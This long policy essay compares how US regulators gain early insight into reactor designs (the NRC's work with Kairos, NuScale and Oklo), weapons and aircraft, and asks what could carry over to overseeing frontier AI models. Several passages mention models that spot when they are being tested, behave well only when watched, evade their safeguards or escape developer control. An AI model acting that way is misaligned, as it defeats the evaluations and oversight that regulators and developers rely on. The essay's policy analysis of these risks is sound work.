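# How governments see inside reactors, weapons and aircraft before they are finished, and what carries over to frontier AI

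## What it means for a government to see inside a product before it is sold

Several US government agencies learn about a hazardous product while its maker is still designing it. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, hold technical talks with reactor companies before those companies submit applications. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, agrees with a manufacturer on the rules a new airliner must meet long before the first one carries passengers. Pentagon officials attend design reviews of weapons before anyone builds them. By the time the product is ready, the officials who must judge it or pay for it already know a good deal about how it works and where its engineers had trouble.

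Frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) have no settled arrangement of this kind. Private companies develop them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test the most advanced ones. Comparisons with the older industries are common, and not only among critics of the AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, has drawn one with the FAA. Whether such a comparison helps depends on what officials in each industry could see, what gave them the right to see it, and what they could do about it.

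### Insight and approval

Insight is what a government knows about a product under development, whether or not it has the power to stop it. Approval is the legal permission required to build, operate or sell the product. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known regulators have both insight and the power to approve. Engineers at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, study a reactor's design at length before the agency grants the license a utility needs to run it.

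A government can approve a product with almost no insight into it. To sell a new Wi-Fi router in the United States, a company needs an authorization under Federal Communications Commission rules. It gets one by sending a finished sample to a laboratory, and no official follows the router's design before then.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. Developers must also report on those internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. An official who reads an alarming report has no statutory limit on risk to hold the developer to, and the developer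 needs no permission to continue.

The line between insight and approval is less clear in practice than in the definitions. NASA, the US space agency, buys rocket launches from private companies. Its launch policy defines insight as knowledge that its staff gain by following selected metrics and milestones, reading documents, and attending meetings, reviews and tests. Under the same policy, NASA also approves selected matters. It can also object to a contractor's plan because of something its staff learned through insight, so insight at NASA carries a little of the force of approval. The policy dates from 2006, and NASA revalidated it in 2023.

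The value of approving a product without seeing inside it depends on whether tests of the finished product can reveal the danger. With a router, the worry is radio interference, which a laboratory can measure. It is doubtful that tests of a finished AI model can reveal its dangers as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between a model's results in tests before release and its behavior in real use, and says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment. A government that waited for the finished model would be relying on some of the weaker evidence available. Access to training records and earlier versions probably wouldn't close the gap, but it would give officials other evidence to consider.

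Proposals for AI differ in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would start by requiring developers to notify the government of planned large training runs, which is insight. It would let this requirement grow over time into advance approval of particular runs. It separately proposes a "release gate", where regulators use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model may be released. A legislature could adopt the notification requirement without the rest.

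### Three legal footings

The older industries reached early access by different legal routes, and the route matters because it determines what a company loses by keeping quiet.

Federal law forbids anyone to build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a license, and the applicant must show that the plant is safe. A company that withholds its analysis only delays its own entry to the market, so reactor developers often go to the NRC early and voluntarily.

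Anyone can design an aircraft without permission, but a manufacturer opens its work to the FAA because an airliner without a certificate has no buyers. The FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The factory may then build hundreds or thousands of aircraft to that design, and each one needs its own airworthiness certificate.

In defense, the Pentagon is the customer, and its right to attend reviews and see test data comes from the contract its supplier signed. How much it can see depends on how the contract is written. When NASA bought crew flights to the space station at a fixed price, it included a special clause so that its inspectors could look at the development work as well as the finished service. A company that develops a product with its own money for other customers has not signed such a clause.

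No US statute requires the developer of a frontier model to apply for a license or certificate before training or release, and a government contract gives access only to what the contract covers. The California and New York laws therefore rely on a fourth basis for access, a duty to disclose on its own. This is weaker than a licensing requirement because a reactor company that submits a thin document delays its own license, whereas an AI developer isn't waiting for an approval that a thin report could delay.

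### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model is a very large neural network, which is software that turns inputs into outputs using billions of numerical settings called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a model into six stages, beginning with collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and a training procedure, not a person, adjusts the weights after each round of mistakes until the network learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

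Engineers then make the model useful through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalizes unwanted ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. The developer then builds the model into a product with an interface and filters, deploys it to users, and monitors and updates it.

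The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI based on 38 models. Epoch AI also calculated that runs longer than about nine months (the range is roughly six to fourteen) aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would do better. Before the final run that produces the named model, companies also run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release, according to another Epoch AI analysis.

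During training, developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints or snapshots, and staff can run and test each one as a model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, reports that early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, and that Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff got access on February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

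So the company was using the model before it had finished making it. This is called internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. The period of internal use varies a lot in length. Delaney and colleagues report about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, and take the three weeks of outside testing before GPT-5's release as a sign that the period has shortened. That evidence is thin because the three weeks measure how long one outside evaluator had access, and OpenAI's own testing may have begun earlier. Delaney and colleagues partly concede this in a note. Epoch AI says the delay between the end of training and a public announcement is generally "weeks or months".

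Some models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats a model being used only inside the company for its whole life as one of the normal cases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raised the possibility that developers test such models less thoroughly than the ones they release, but acknowledged that this was speculation because outside information was lacking. Anthropic's remark that its 24-hour review was a first gives this concern some support. Rules that start at release do not cover any of this internal use.

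The product isn't final at release either. Developers go on fine-tuning a model without repeating pre-training, and they can sell one model in several forms. Anthropic (2026), for example, described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single model. Developers are also in a hurry to release. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in June 2026 that they recover a significant fraction of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts (quoted in Willison, 2026). If he is right, an approval process that starts when training ends costs developers money even when the model is approved. Officials who can see inside the model during training need not delay its release, provided they can keep pace.

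### The dispute over analogies

Scholars have argued for years about whether nuclear history is any guide to AI. The fullest survey is Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI. She sorts them into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the failed plans of the 1940s for international control;
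- international security, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, where many authors discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material;
- domestic safety regulation, where authors look to the NRC and the FAA as models for oversight.

The last of these, which Hatz describes as relatively new and "quite optimistic", includes early access to unfinished products. It calls for oversight of development and testing as well as deployment, and for deep technical expertise inside the regulator.

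Hatz accepts that AI differs from nuclear weapons but denies that the differences make nuclear precedents useless for AI. The standard objection is that AI is general-purpose, with uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military hardware. Critics add that software is hard to detect, that private firms lead its development, that it changes fast, and that people disagree about its dangers. But a precedent can supply concepts, or make a bold proposal thinkable, without resembling AI closely. We can also learn from where a precedent doesn't fit. Researchers who examined the IAEA model found that inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than software, and several concluded that governments should watch the physical inputs to AI, above all advanced chips.

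This seems right as a defense of the research, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to copy a procedure. Hatz's examples of analogies that are useful despite fitting poorly come mostly from diplomacy and strategy, whereas the writers on domestic safety want to borrow working procedures, which have to fit AI. Her selection rules also excluded works that made no recommendation for AI, so the 43 she included probably overrepresent writers who had found something to use.

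The general-purpose objection changes when AI is compared with reactors and airliners instead of bombs. A reactor makes heat for electricity and an airliner carries people, so a regulator can list the ways each might fail at its job. A general-purpose model has no single job, so the list of its possible failures has no obvious end. This is a serious problem for approval, which needs a standard to approve against, but a smaller one for insight, because officials can learn a lot about a model without a complete theory of how it might go wrong.

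Belfield gives the best reason to think the nuclear comparison is closer than it sounds. Frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive data centers, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But he says his case would weaken if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found some movement in that direction, with more of the recent gains coming from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used.

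### What to compare

These regimes can be compared on five features. One is the trigger, the event that gives officials access. In the older industries, it is an application or a signed contract. For AI, the usual candidate is a threshold of training compute, often 10^26 operations. Belfield defends compute as a proxy for dangerous abilities because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a rule tied to the abilities themselves would start too late. The proxy becomes less reliable as more of the gains in ability come after pre-training.

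Officials can review an aircraft's drawings and prototype, but an AI model has a training plan, a series of checkpoints, perhaps a "helpful only" version without safeguards, and a finished system with filters around it. Officials may learn little about one of these from testing another.

Officials also need a standard to judge the product by. The FAA and an applicant agree on a certification basis, the set of rules that the applicant's aircraft must meet. Some papers in Hatz's review argue that AI developers should show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance. This is close to nuclear practice and very different from the California and New York laws, under which developers write their own plans.

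Different parties may do the inspecting, even within one industry. The FAA delegates some certification findings to manufacturers' own staff, who act on its behalf. For AI, some proposals in the review would have private firms audit governance and security under public supervision, and reserve the most safety-critical model tests for a public body.

The last part is what a company must report without being asked. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures about models that developers use internally, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Some items are specific, such as how long a model usually runs without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Developers would publish summaries and send the sensitive details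 to regulators and trusted outsiders, because publishing everything could help competitors or help a misaligned model evade its safeguards.

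## How US nuclear regulators review a reactor design before an application is filed

Reactor developers can voluntarily show their work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for years before they apply for a license, which the agency calls pre-application engagement. Its commissioners have encouraged "the earliest possible interaction" since 2008, mainly for advanced reactors, many of which use coolants and fuels that NRC staff have little experience licensing.

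Only some of what NRC staff tell a developer before it applies carries legal weight. The NRC ranked the possible outcomes in *A Regulatory Review Roadmap For Non-Light Water Reactors* (2017). The weakest is an exchange of information. Next is initial feedback, which may be one engineer's view in a meeting and doesn't bind the agency even when staff put it in a letter. Above that is a conditional finding, in which staff accept a feature or method provided that later tests come out as expected. The strongest is a conclusive finding, which has no such condition.

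Staff don't reopen either kind of finding as long as its conditions hold and no design change undermines it. But the commissioners who head the agency can still decide otherwise, and the matter can come up again in a licensing hearing. The NRC as a whole is committed only to its final positions, such as regulations and issued licenses, which it can change only through set procedures.

### From the first plan to the draft application

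A developer usually starts with a regulatory engagement plan, which sets out what it will send the NRC, when, and what kind of answer it wants each time. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has published a list of suggested topics for the plan but sets no minimum content. The plan does not commit anyone to a technical position. In *Pre-Application Activities for Advanced Reactors*, the NRC counts a developer as active if it has filed a plan or has a substantial history of contact, and as inactive after a year without contact.

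NRC staff then meet with the company, in public unless the agenda includes company secrets or security details. Staff ask preliminary questions and explain what they would need for a formal review. They publish summaries afterwards, but the NRC says these rarely record findings.

In a white paper, the developer makes a proposal or asks a question, such as whether a particular regulation applies to an unusual design. Staff usually reply with a feedback letter, which is more considered than a remark in a meeting but gives less certainty than the answer to a topical report.

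A topical report is a complete technical account of one safety question that NRC staff can judge independently of any particular application. In *Pre-Application Topical Reports*, the NRC asks developers to meet staff three to six months before submitting one. Staff send questions, the developer revises the report, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that Congress established in 1957, may give its views. Staff then issue a safety evaluation that accepts the report's approach, often within stated limits. If a later application stays within those limits, staff will not review the subject again.

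Audits let staff examine records that a developer holds but has not filed. Early audits usually cover the probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are and what would follow from them. In its draft staff paper *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021), the NRC asked developers to let staff audit the peer review of that assessment, including how the developer dealt with the reviewers' criticisms. The developer gets feedback but no finding. The staff learn which parts of the plant carry the most risk, so they know where to focus when the application arrives.

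The last step is a readiness assessment of the draft application, ideally at least six months before filing. Under the NRC's internal instruction, *Preapplication Readiness Assessment* (2020), the company gives NRC staff access to the full draft, supporting reports, sample calculations and people who can answer questions. Staff brief the company daily and send a report within 45 days. They may point out gaps, but may not make safety findings or suggest wording that would make a passage acceptable. A good report does not guarantee that the NRC will accept the application for review.

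These assessments can be blunt. In November 2022, staff who had read a draft from the reactor company NuScale in its electronic reading room found "several challenging and/or significant issues", Utility Dive reported. They also said the draft lacked information they needed to evaluate the reactor core. NuScale still had time to respond before filing.

### Why staff can review methods before a design exists

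The guidance now in force is Appendix A of the NRC's *Review of Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Advanced Reactor Applications* (2024), numbered DANU-ISG-2022-01. (The NRC's own web page for pre-applicants gives the number as -05, which belongs to guidance on organization and staffing.) It names these candidates for early topical reports:

- principal design criteria, the basic requirements that the plant's safety equipment must meet;
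- the process for choosing which accidents to analyze and which equipment counts as safety-related;
- fuel qualification, the evidence that the fuel will perform as the safety analysis assumes;
- the source term, meaning the radioactive material that could escape;
- the quality assurance program;
- accident analysis methods, with the tests that check the computer programs behind them.

Very few of these require finished drawings. The NRC notes that most concern methods or design fundamentals. The developer asks whether a proposed method would be good enough, and staff can answer that before anyone has the results.

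One example is Kairos Power, a California company designing a reactor that is cooled by molten fluoride salt and uses fuel in the form of pebbles. Each pebble holds many tiny uranium particles whose coatings are the main barrier against a radioactive release. To qualify the pebbles, Kairos proposed crushing some between steel plates and dropping others from at least as high as any fall they could suffer in the plant or in transport. It would test unused pebbles at room temperature, when they are weakest, because published experiments showed that heat and irradiation make the material stronger. The NRC accepted the tests in its *Final Safety Evaluation for Topical Report "Fuel Qualification Methodology"* (2023).

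Staff can approve a method without approving its outcome. In the same evaluation, they accepted Kairos's plan to measure how the pebbles react with salt and air, but expressly made no finding on the formulas Kairos would derive for its computer models. They also limited the use of existing data from a government fuel-testing program to the conditions that program had covered. Kairos wants to run its power reactor beyond most of those conditions, so it will need more data first.

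Early review can also waste time. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned in *Lessons Learned from ACRS Reviews of New Reactor Applications* (2026) that topical reports consisting mostly of concepts or plans "offer limited value". Staff end up attaching long lists of conditions, and the developer appears to have made progress when it hasn't. The Kairos fuel report was also a plan, in a sense, but it included temperature ranges, forces and pass marks that staff could check.

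### Kairos from 2018 to 2026

Kairos Power met NRC staff on November 7, 2018, to discuss its first topical report, on principal design criteria, and submitted the report on December 21. In its cover letter, Kairos said it was assuming 12-month reviews, but this one took longer. On April 1, 2020, more than 15 months after the submission, Jim Tomkins of Kairos was still sending comments on the NRC's draft evaluation, in an email headed *PDC Topical SE* (2020).

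The company submitted its quality assurance report on May 15, 2020, and its fuel report on June 30. The NRC took 32 months to review the fuel report. Its staff sent questions in November 2020 and August 2021, held six closed meetings with the company between October 2021 and June 2022, and received two revisions. The staff briefed the advisory committee twice in autumn 2022 and issued the final evaluation on March 2, 2023.

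By then Kairos had already applied for a permit to build Hermes, a test reactor. The NRC had accepted that application for review in November 2021, according to Power Magazine. The term "pre-application" is therefore slightly loose. An applicant may cite a topical report that NRC staff are still reviewing, as long as the staff approve it before the NRC issues the permit or license.

NRC staff used the design criteria they had already approved when they reviewed both the fuel report and Kairos's safety analysis methods. By February 2026, the agency's project page, *Kairos*, listed 15 topical reports, and staff had responded to all but the one on operator training. Staff also returned to a report they had already reviewed, and on April 1, 2026, they finished evaluating a revised version of the source term report.

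It is hard to say whether pre-application work saved time overall. The NRC finished reviewing a follow-on plant, Hermes 2, nearly four months early and with about 60% fewer resources than expected. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, Andrea Veil, who then headed the NRC's reactor office, credited insights from the previous Kairos review. A second application for a similar plant would probably have gone faster even without pre-application work, so this is only weak evidence that such work saves time.

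### What developers get, and what they pay

In the 2021 paper, NRC staff offered developers that completed the recommended early work a review schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one, with some allowance for the complexity of the design. The initial check of whether an application is complete enough to review could take as little as two weeks. In return, the developer had to answer questions on time, avoid substantive changes after filing, and not change the design significantly between the early talks and the application. The last condition matters most, because a developer that redesigns its reactor may lose the benefit of reviews it has already paid for.

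The paper was a draft without management or legal approval. When the NRC adopted the offer as guidance in 2024, it kept the six months but weakened the promise. The draft said that staff "will" set a shorter schedule, while the guidance says that early work "would allow" them to set one.

The standard schedule has since become shorter. An executive order of May 2025 calls for a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months, and the NRC says in its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) that it has aligned its standard schedules with the order's 12- and 18-month periods. Staff finished the safety evaluation for a reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, in June 2026, less than a year after accepting the application. If every applicant gets a fast review, the promise of a faster one is less of an incentive to do pre-application work. But the order starts the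 clock at the "first required step", and pre-application work is voluntary, so it should not count toward the deadline. Staff facing a tight deadline have good reason to want the hard questions settled before the clock starts.

The guidance may well change again, since the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor licensing rules in July 2026. Under staff guidance from January 2026, NRC staff can also learn early by observing other federal departments as they authorize reactors, and the NRC will treat this like pre-application work.

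Developers pay the NRC by the hour for its staff's time. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the ordinary rate at $337 and a reduced rate of $154 for advanced-reactor applicants and pre-applicants. Congress ordered the discount in 2024, and the NRC does not recover the difference from other companies' fees. From October 2026, fixed caps also apply to fees for work that ends in a safety evaluation, such as a topical report review.

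NRC staff reported in slides for the *Advanced Reactor Landscape Commission Meeting* (2026) that seven completed application reviews took an average of 16 months, 18,000 staff hours and $6.6 million. At the reduced rate, 18,000 hours would cost about $2.8 million, excluding any contractor charges.

### What an AI counterpart would look like

An AI developer could similarly seek early review of its evaluation methods and safeguards. Before a training run ends, it would send a government reviewer its method for deciding whether the new model is dangerous. The obvious US reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

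For the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the report would specify the test tasks, how hard the testers will try to draw out the model's abilities, and the score at which the company must add protections. A second report could cover the protections, such as filters around the model, and how long they must withstand skilled attackers. Reviewers could argue about this before the model exists. A general promise to test for dangerous abilities would not be enough, for the reason the reactor committee gave.

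Kairos waited 32 months for an answer on fuel, which is longer than anyone spends training a frontier model. An AI review would have to take weeks, or developers would have to be able to reuse an approved method for several models in a row. Reuse seems possible for some safeguards but less likely for tests of ability, because reviewers learn little from a test once every new model passes it easily.

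A deeper difficulty is knowing which way a test errs. NRC staff could accept a room-temperature test because they knew real conditions would make the pebbles stronger. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI models. The nearest equivalent is to test a "helpful only" version, which should show something closer to the worst that a determined user could get out of the model. This wouldn't reveal much about a model that behaves well only because it detects signs that it is being watched. Reviewers would need to attach limits, as NRC staff did for Kairos, so that approval lapses if, for example, a new model identifies the tests much more often than its predecessors did.

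An AI company has no license to wait for, so it would need some reward other than a shorter wait to take part. California or New York could amend their laws so that using an approved method satisfies part of a developer's duties, and federal agencies buying a model could accept the results without repeating the tests. If Congress ever required a review before release, agreed methods could shorten it.

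Governments could also reward companies for early access by sharing sensitive information, which would need no new license or waiting period. In the 2021 paper, NRC staff asked reactor developers for a plan to protect sensitive security information. Once staff approve the plan, they can share such information with the developer, which can then design the plant with attacks in mind. Governments likewise hold classified knowledge about weapons that AI companies lack and would need for realistic tests. Companies might be willing to give officials an early look at their methods in exchange for some of it. This would do little to reduce the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, because officials probably know less about that risk than the companies do.

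## How a reactor design is certified and what certification settles

After early talks with NRC staff, a reactor developer can ask the agency to certify its design. The NRC approves a standard design separately from any site, and certifies it by writing it into federal regulations. A utility that wants to build the reactor cites the certification in its license application, and NRC staff do not review the certified parts again.

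NuScale Power went through the whole process with the first small modular reactor the NRC reviewed. One building would hold up to 12 reactor modules of 50 megawatts each, partly submerged in a shared pool. Water circulates through each core without pumps, and the safety systems work without electricity, so the plant has no emergency diesel generators.

### From the application to the rule

NuScale dated its application December 31, 2016. It ran to 12,000 pages, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, which argues for simpler licensing. NRC staff first check whether an application contains enough information to review it on a predictable schedule. They do not judge safety at this stage. The NRC accepted NuScale's application for review on March 23, 2017.

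Staff then send the company written questions, known as requests for additional information. The answers become supplements to the application, according to the NRC's *Requests for Additional Information Regarding the NuScale US600 Design*. The NRC had proposed 30 days for each answer, but NuScale asked for 60 and met that longer deadline about 70% of the time. Some questions took many rounds. The NRC's index of the questions lists six responses to one about earthquake analysis.

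Staff also audit records the company has not filed, as they can before it applies. If they need something from an audit to support a safety finding, the company must put it on the formal record. Bergman (2021), NuScale's vice president for regulatory affairs, writes in *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* that the company made about two million pages available for review or audit.

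Staff use all this to write a safety evaluation, which goes through several versions. For NuScale, they finished a version with open items in July 2019 and one without open items in December 2019. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards held about 40 meetings on the design, lasting about 440 hours, and sent its final letter to the commissioners in July 2020. On August 28, staff issued the final safety evaluation, 41 months after accepting the application.

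Three weeks later, someone used the NRC's formal dissent procedure to challenge the analysis of how the reactor building would respond to an earthquake. A review panel rejected the challenge, and the dissenter appealed. The agency's top staff official then told the reactor office to document its reasoning on one disputed method. In May 2022 that office concluded that the evaluation could stand.

Meanwhile the NRC was turning the evaluation into a regulation. It published a proposed rule in July 2021 and took public comments for 105 days. The final rule, the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), took effect on February 21, 2023, more than six years after NuScale applied.

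Bergman put the cost of developing the application and getting it reviewed at more than half a billion dollars, and the NRC's review at over 250,000 hours. Those hours are near the top of the range for the six certifications in NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2023), which averaged about 179,000. At the NRC's 2022 rate of $290 an hour, 250,000 hours would cost about $73 million, or roughly a seventh of NuScale's total, so most of the money went on the company's own work. That work included both engineering and testing that any serious reactor company would have to do and work that only the regulator wanted, but NuScale's total doesn't separate them.

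### A design that changed during the review

In *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), NRC staff praised NuScale's early talks and topical reports but found that the company had applied with important parts of the design unfinished. For example, it had not completed the piping design and did the required calculations while staff were reviewing the application.

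A small valve caused more trouble. It keeps the emergency cooling valves shut while the reactor is at high pressure, because opening them too early could damage the fuel. NuScale had left the valve out of the design it described in its first meetings with staff, and had no test results for it when the company applied. When NuScale tested the valve system during the review, it had to make many changes. Staff and NuScale also disagreed about whether the safety analysis should assume that the valve might fail to close. NuScale took the dispute to the commissioners, who told staff in July 2019 not to make that assumption.

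Staff tracked 29 "highly challenging issues", some caused by an incomplete design or missing data. They now want each application to list everything that is still unfinished or likely to change.

They also criticized themselves. Reviewers worked in separate branches and did not always know how much the part they reviewed mattered to the overall risk. They sometimes sent written questions when an audit would have shown them what to ask. The agency gave NuScale a schedule but no cost estimate.

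The steam generators show how a gap can get through a long review. In the October 2018 version of the application, NuScale stated that devices at the inlets of the steam generator tubes would prevent an unstable flow called density wave oscillation. In the August 2019 version, it said the devices would only reduce the oscillations "to acceptable limits". Staff relied on these statements in their evaluation, and noticed inconsistencies and gaps in NuScale's information only after issuing the December 2019 version of that evaluation. The company had tested the devices only with water flowing steadily forward, but the oscillations could reverse the flow. A broken device could damage several tubes at once and interfere with core cooling.

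The NRC certified the design anyway, and left this question and two others unresolved. The other two concerned radiation shielding where large pipes pass through a wall, and leaks from a system that monitors combustible gas after an accident. Whoever applies to build the plant must resolve all three. Bergman objected that the gas monitoring question did not need to be left open, and complained that NuScale had learned the staff's final position only from the finished evaluation and the draft rule. He asked for a formal appeals process. NRC staff replied that applicants could already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners.

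### What finality covers

Once the NRC has certified a design, the questions it resolved are closed, which lawyers call finality. Opponents of a particular plant have no right to reopen them in that plant's licensing hearing. The NRC itself can change a certified design only through a new rule and only for listed reasons, such as protecting public health and safety or correcting a material error. Such a change normally applies to every plant of that design.

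Certification also limits builders' freedom to change the design. The most important design information, called Tier 1, can change only through a new rule or an exemption from the NRC. The rest, called Tier 2, is more detailed, and a plant's owner can change some of it without NRC approval if the change meets set criteria. Under the 2023 rule, companies had 15 years to cite NuScale's certificate, and it would remain valid for the life of any plant licensed using it.

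A developer can instead seek a standard design approval, which the NRC grants without making a rule. An approval gives less protection than a certificate because it doesn't bind the commissioners or members of the public. It does bind NRC staff and the advisory committee unless significant new information or other good cause appears, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates. It is also much faster to get. NuScale received one for its 50-megawatt design in September 2020, a month after the safety evaluation and more than two years before the certificate.

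The NRC approves a design on paper, and a builder could still depart from it by mistake. A certified design therefore comes with a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with a result that the finished plant must achieve. The plant may not operate until the commissioners find that it has met these criteria. Some properties show up only once the reactor contains fuel, so the NRC can also require tests during startup as conditions of the license. In a NuScale plant, these tests would check whether flowing water makes the steam generator tubes vibrate harmfully.

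### Oklo's application

Oklo, a California company, applied in March 2020 for a license to build and run Aurora, a reactor of about 1.5 megawatts, in Idaho. Aurora's design was not certified, so the application had to cover the entire reactor as well as the site. NRC staff found large gaps in the application. They usually hold such an application for up to six months while the company fills the gaps, but they accepted Oklo's and devised a new two-step review. In the first step, which they expected to take five months, they would settle a few basic matters so that they could plan the rest.

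Staff never finished that step. They asked how Oklo had identified the worst accident it considered credible, and why it believed that no safety-grade equipment was needed to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. NRC's *Oklo Inc* (2022), the letter that ended the review, describes meetings, audits and written questions that produced mainly concepts. The review paused in December 2020 at Oklo's request. The company submitted two topical reports the following July and revised them in October after staff judged them incomplete, but staff found nothing new of substance in the revisions.

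The NRC denied the application on January 6, 2022, and left Oklo free to apply again. It made no finding about whether the reactor was safe, as World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* reported. In its denial letter, the NRC also noted that Oklo had chosen to hold only limited talks with staff before applying. NuScale's application had gaps too, but its engineers filled most of them during the review. NRC staff are partly to blame for the time lost on Aurora, since they could have held the application back until it was more complete.

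Officials who lack the knowledge to judge whether an AI model is safe could still tell that a developer had not explained how it reached its conclusions. They would need a list of what a complete account contains and the power to withhold something the developer needs, as regulators could withhold Oklo's license.

### Faster reviews since 2025

Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which set an 18-month limit on reactor decisions, also called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. It directed the agency to reduce the advisory committee to the minimum the law requires and limit the committee's reviews to "novel or noteworthy" issues.

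The NRC issued the first big new rule, Part 53, in March 2026, and it took effect on April 29. It is voluntary, and the older routes remain open. The NRC wrote its older rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so other designs need exemptions from requirements that make little sense for them. Under Part 53, a developer sets out its own measures of risk and uses a probabilistic risk assessment to show that the plant is safe enough. The NRC can also carry findings about a design from one plant's license into a later certification. Those findings bind the staff and the advisory committee, but not the commissioners or the public.

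Jeremy Bowen, a senior official in the NRC's reactor office, expects approvals to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by at least half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). These are forecasts for a process that has barely begun. The NRC's proposed rewrite of July 2026 goes further and would let companies start some site work under a general license once the agency had accepted their application for review.

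Supporters say that the old rules consumed effort without adding safety. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was "removing the friction in legacy frameworks" written when engineers knew less and had weaker analytical tools. NuScale's experience partly supports him. The NRC granted all 17 exemptions the company requested, including one from a requirement for backup electric power, which its safety systems did not use. Bergman also complained that staff made NuScale analyze accidents far less likely than one in a million per reactor-year, which the commissioners had treated as the limit for a credible accident.

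Critics of NuScale thought even the long review left too much unsettled. Before the reforms, the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER, 2023) wrote that "serious safety concerns" had persisted throughout the process. The steam generators are the best reason to worry about shorter reviews. An 18-month review would have ended in September 2018, almost a year before NuScale weakened its claim about the oscillations and well before staff noticed the gap. But staff might have found the problem much sooner if NuScale had applied with a finished design. A short deadline is safer if the NRC turns away unfinished applications, but the agency will be under pressure to accept them.

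### What finality would be worth for an AI model

Finality avoids the cost of reviewing the same design again for each plant. If a review costs R and n plants use the design, settling it once saves up to (n − 1) × R. The saving is large for a reactor that utilities build dozens of times, but the United States has not built reactors that way recently. By March 2022, the NRC had certified seven designs since the mid-1990s and completed license reviews for 14 reactors, an average of two per design.

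On December 31, 2022, about three weeks before the NRC published the final rule certifying NuScale's original design, the company completed its application for a larger version with six 77-megawatt modules. This time it asked only for a standard design approval, and the NRC finished that review in May 2025. The license applications now in preparation will cite the newer approval, according to NRC's *NuScale Power, LLC*, so the finality of the certificate, which took six years to obtain, has so far been of little use to NuScale.

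An AI model becomes outdated much faster than a reactor design. Dean Ball argued that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release. If so, even an 18-month review would end after the developer had made most of its money from the model. Finality would also avoid few later reviews, because a developer can run any number of copies of a model and no government licenses each copy as the NRC licenses each plant. It would help mainly if several governments, or several agencies buying the same model, each wanted to test it and agreed to accept one review.

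It could also do harm. The behavior of steel and water changes slowly enough that an answer from 2020 is usually still good in 2030, but people can discover a new way around an AI model's safeguards soon after release, and officials would need to reopen the question at once. The weaker protection of a standard design approval suits AI models better, because significant new information is enough to reopen it. Even that protection would be more useful for things that outlast a single model, such as the security of the computers that store the weights.

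The checks on the finished plant may be more useful to copy. If a developer agreed its tests and pass marks with officials early, the officials could check the results when training ends. They would have to rely on these checks more than nuclear regulators do. Engineers can establish most of a reactor's safety from drawings and calculations, and the final inspections mainly confirm that the builder followed them. Nobody can predict a model's behavior nearly as well from its training plan, so approving the plan would settle little.

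## How aircraft certification runs alongside design

The FAA and an aircraft manufacturer agree early on what the manufacturer must prove about a new design, and FAA staff review the evidence while the manufacturer is still designing, building and testing the aircraft. Certifying a new type of aircraft may take five to nine years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026).

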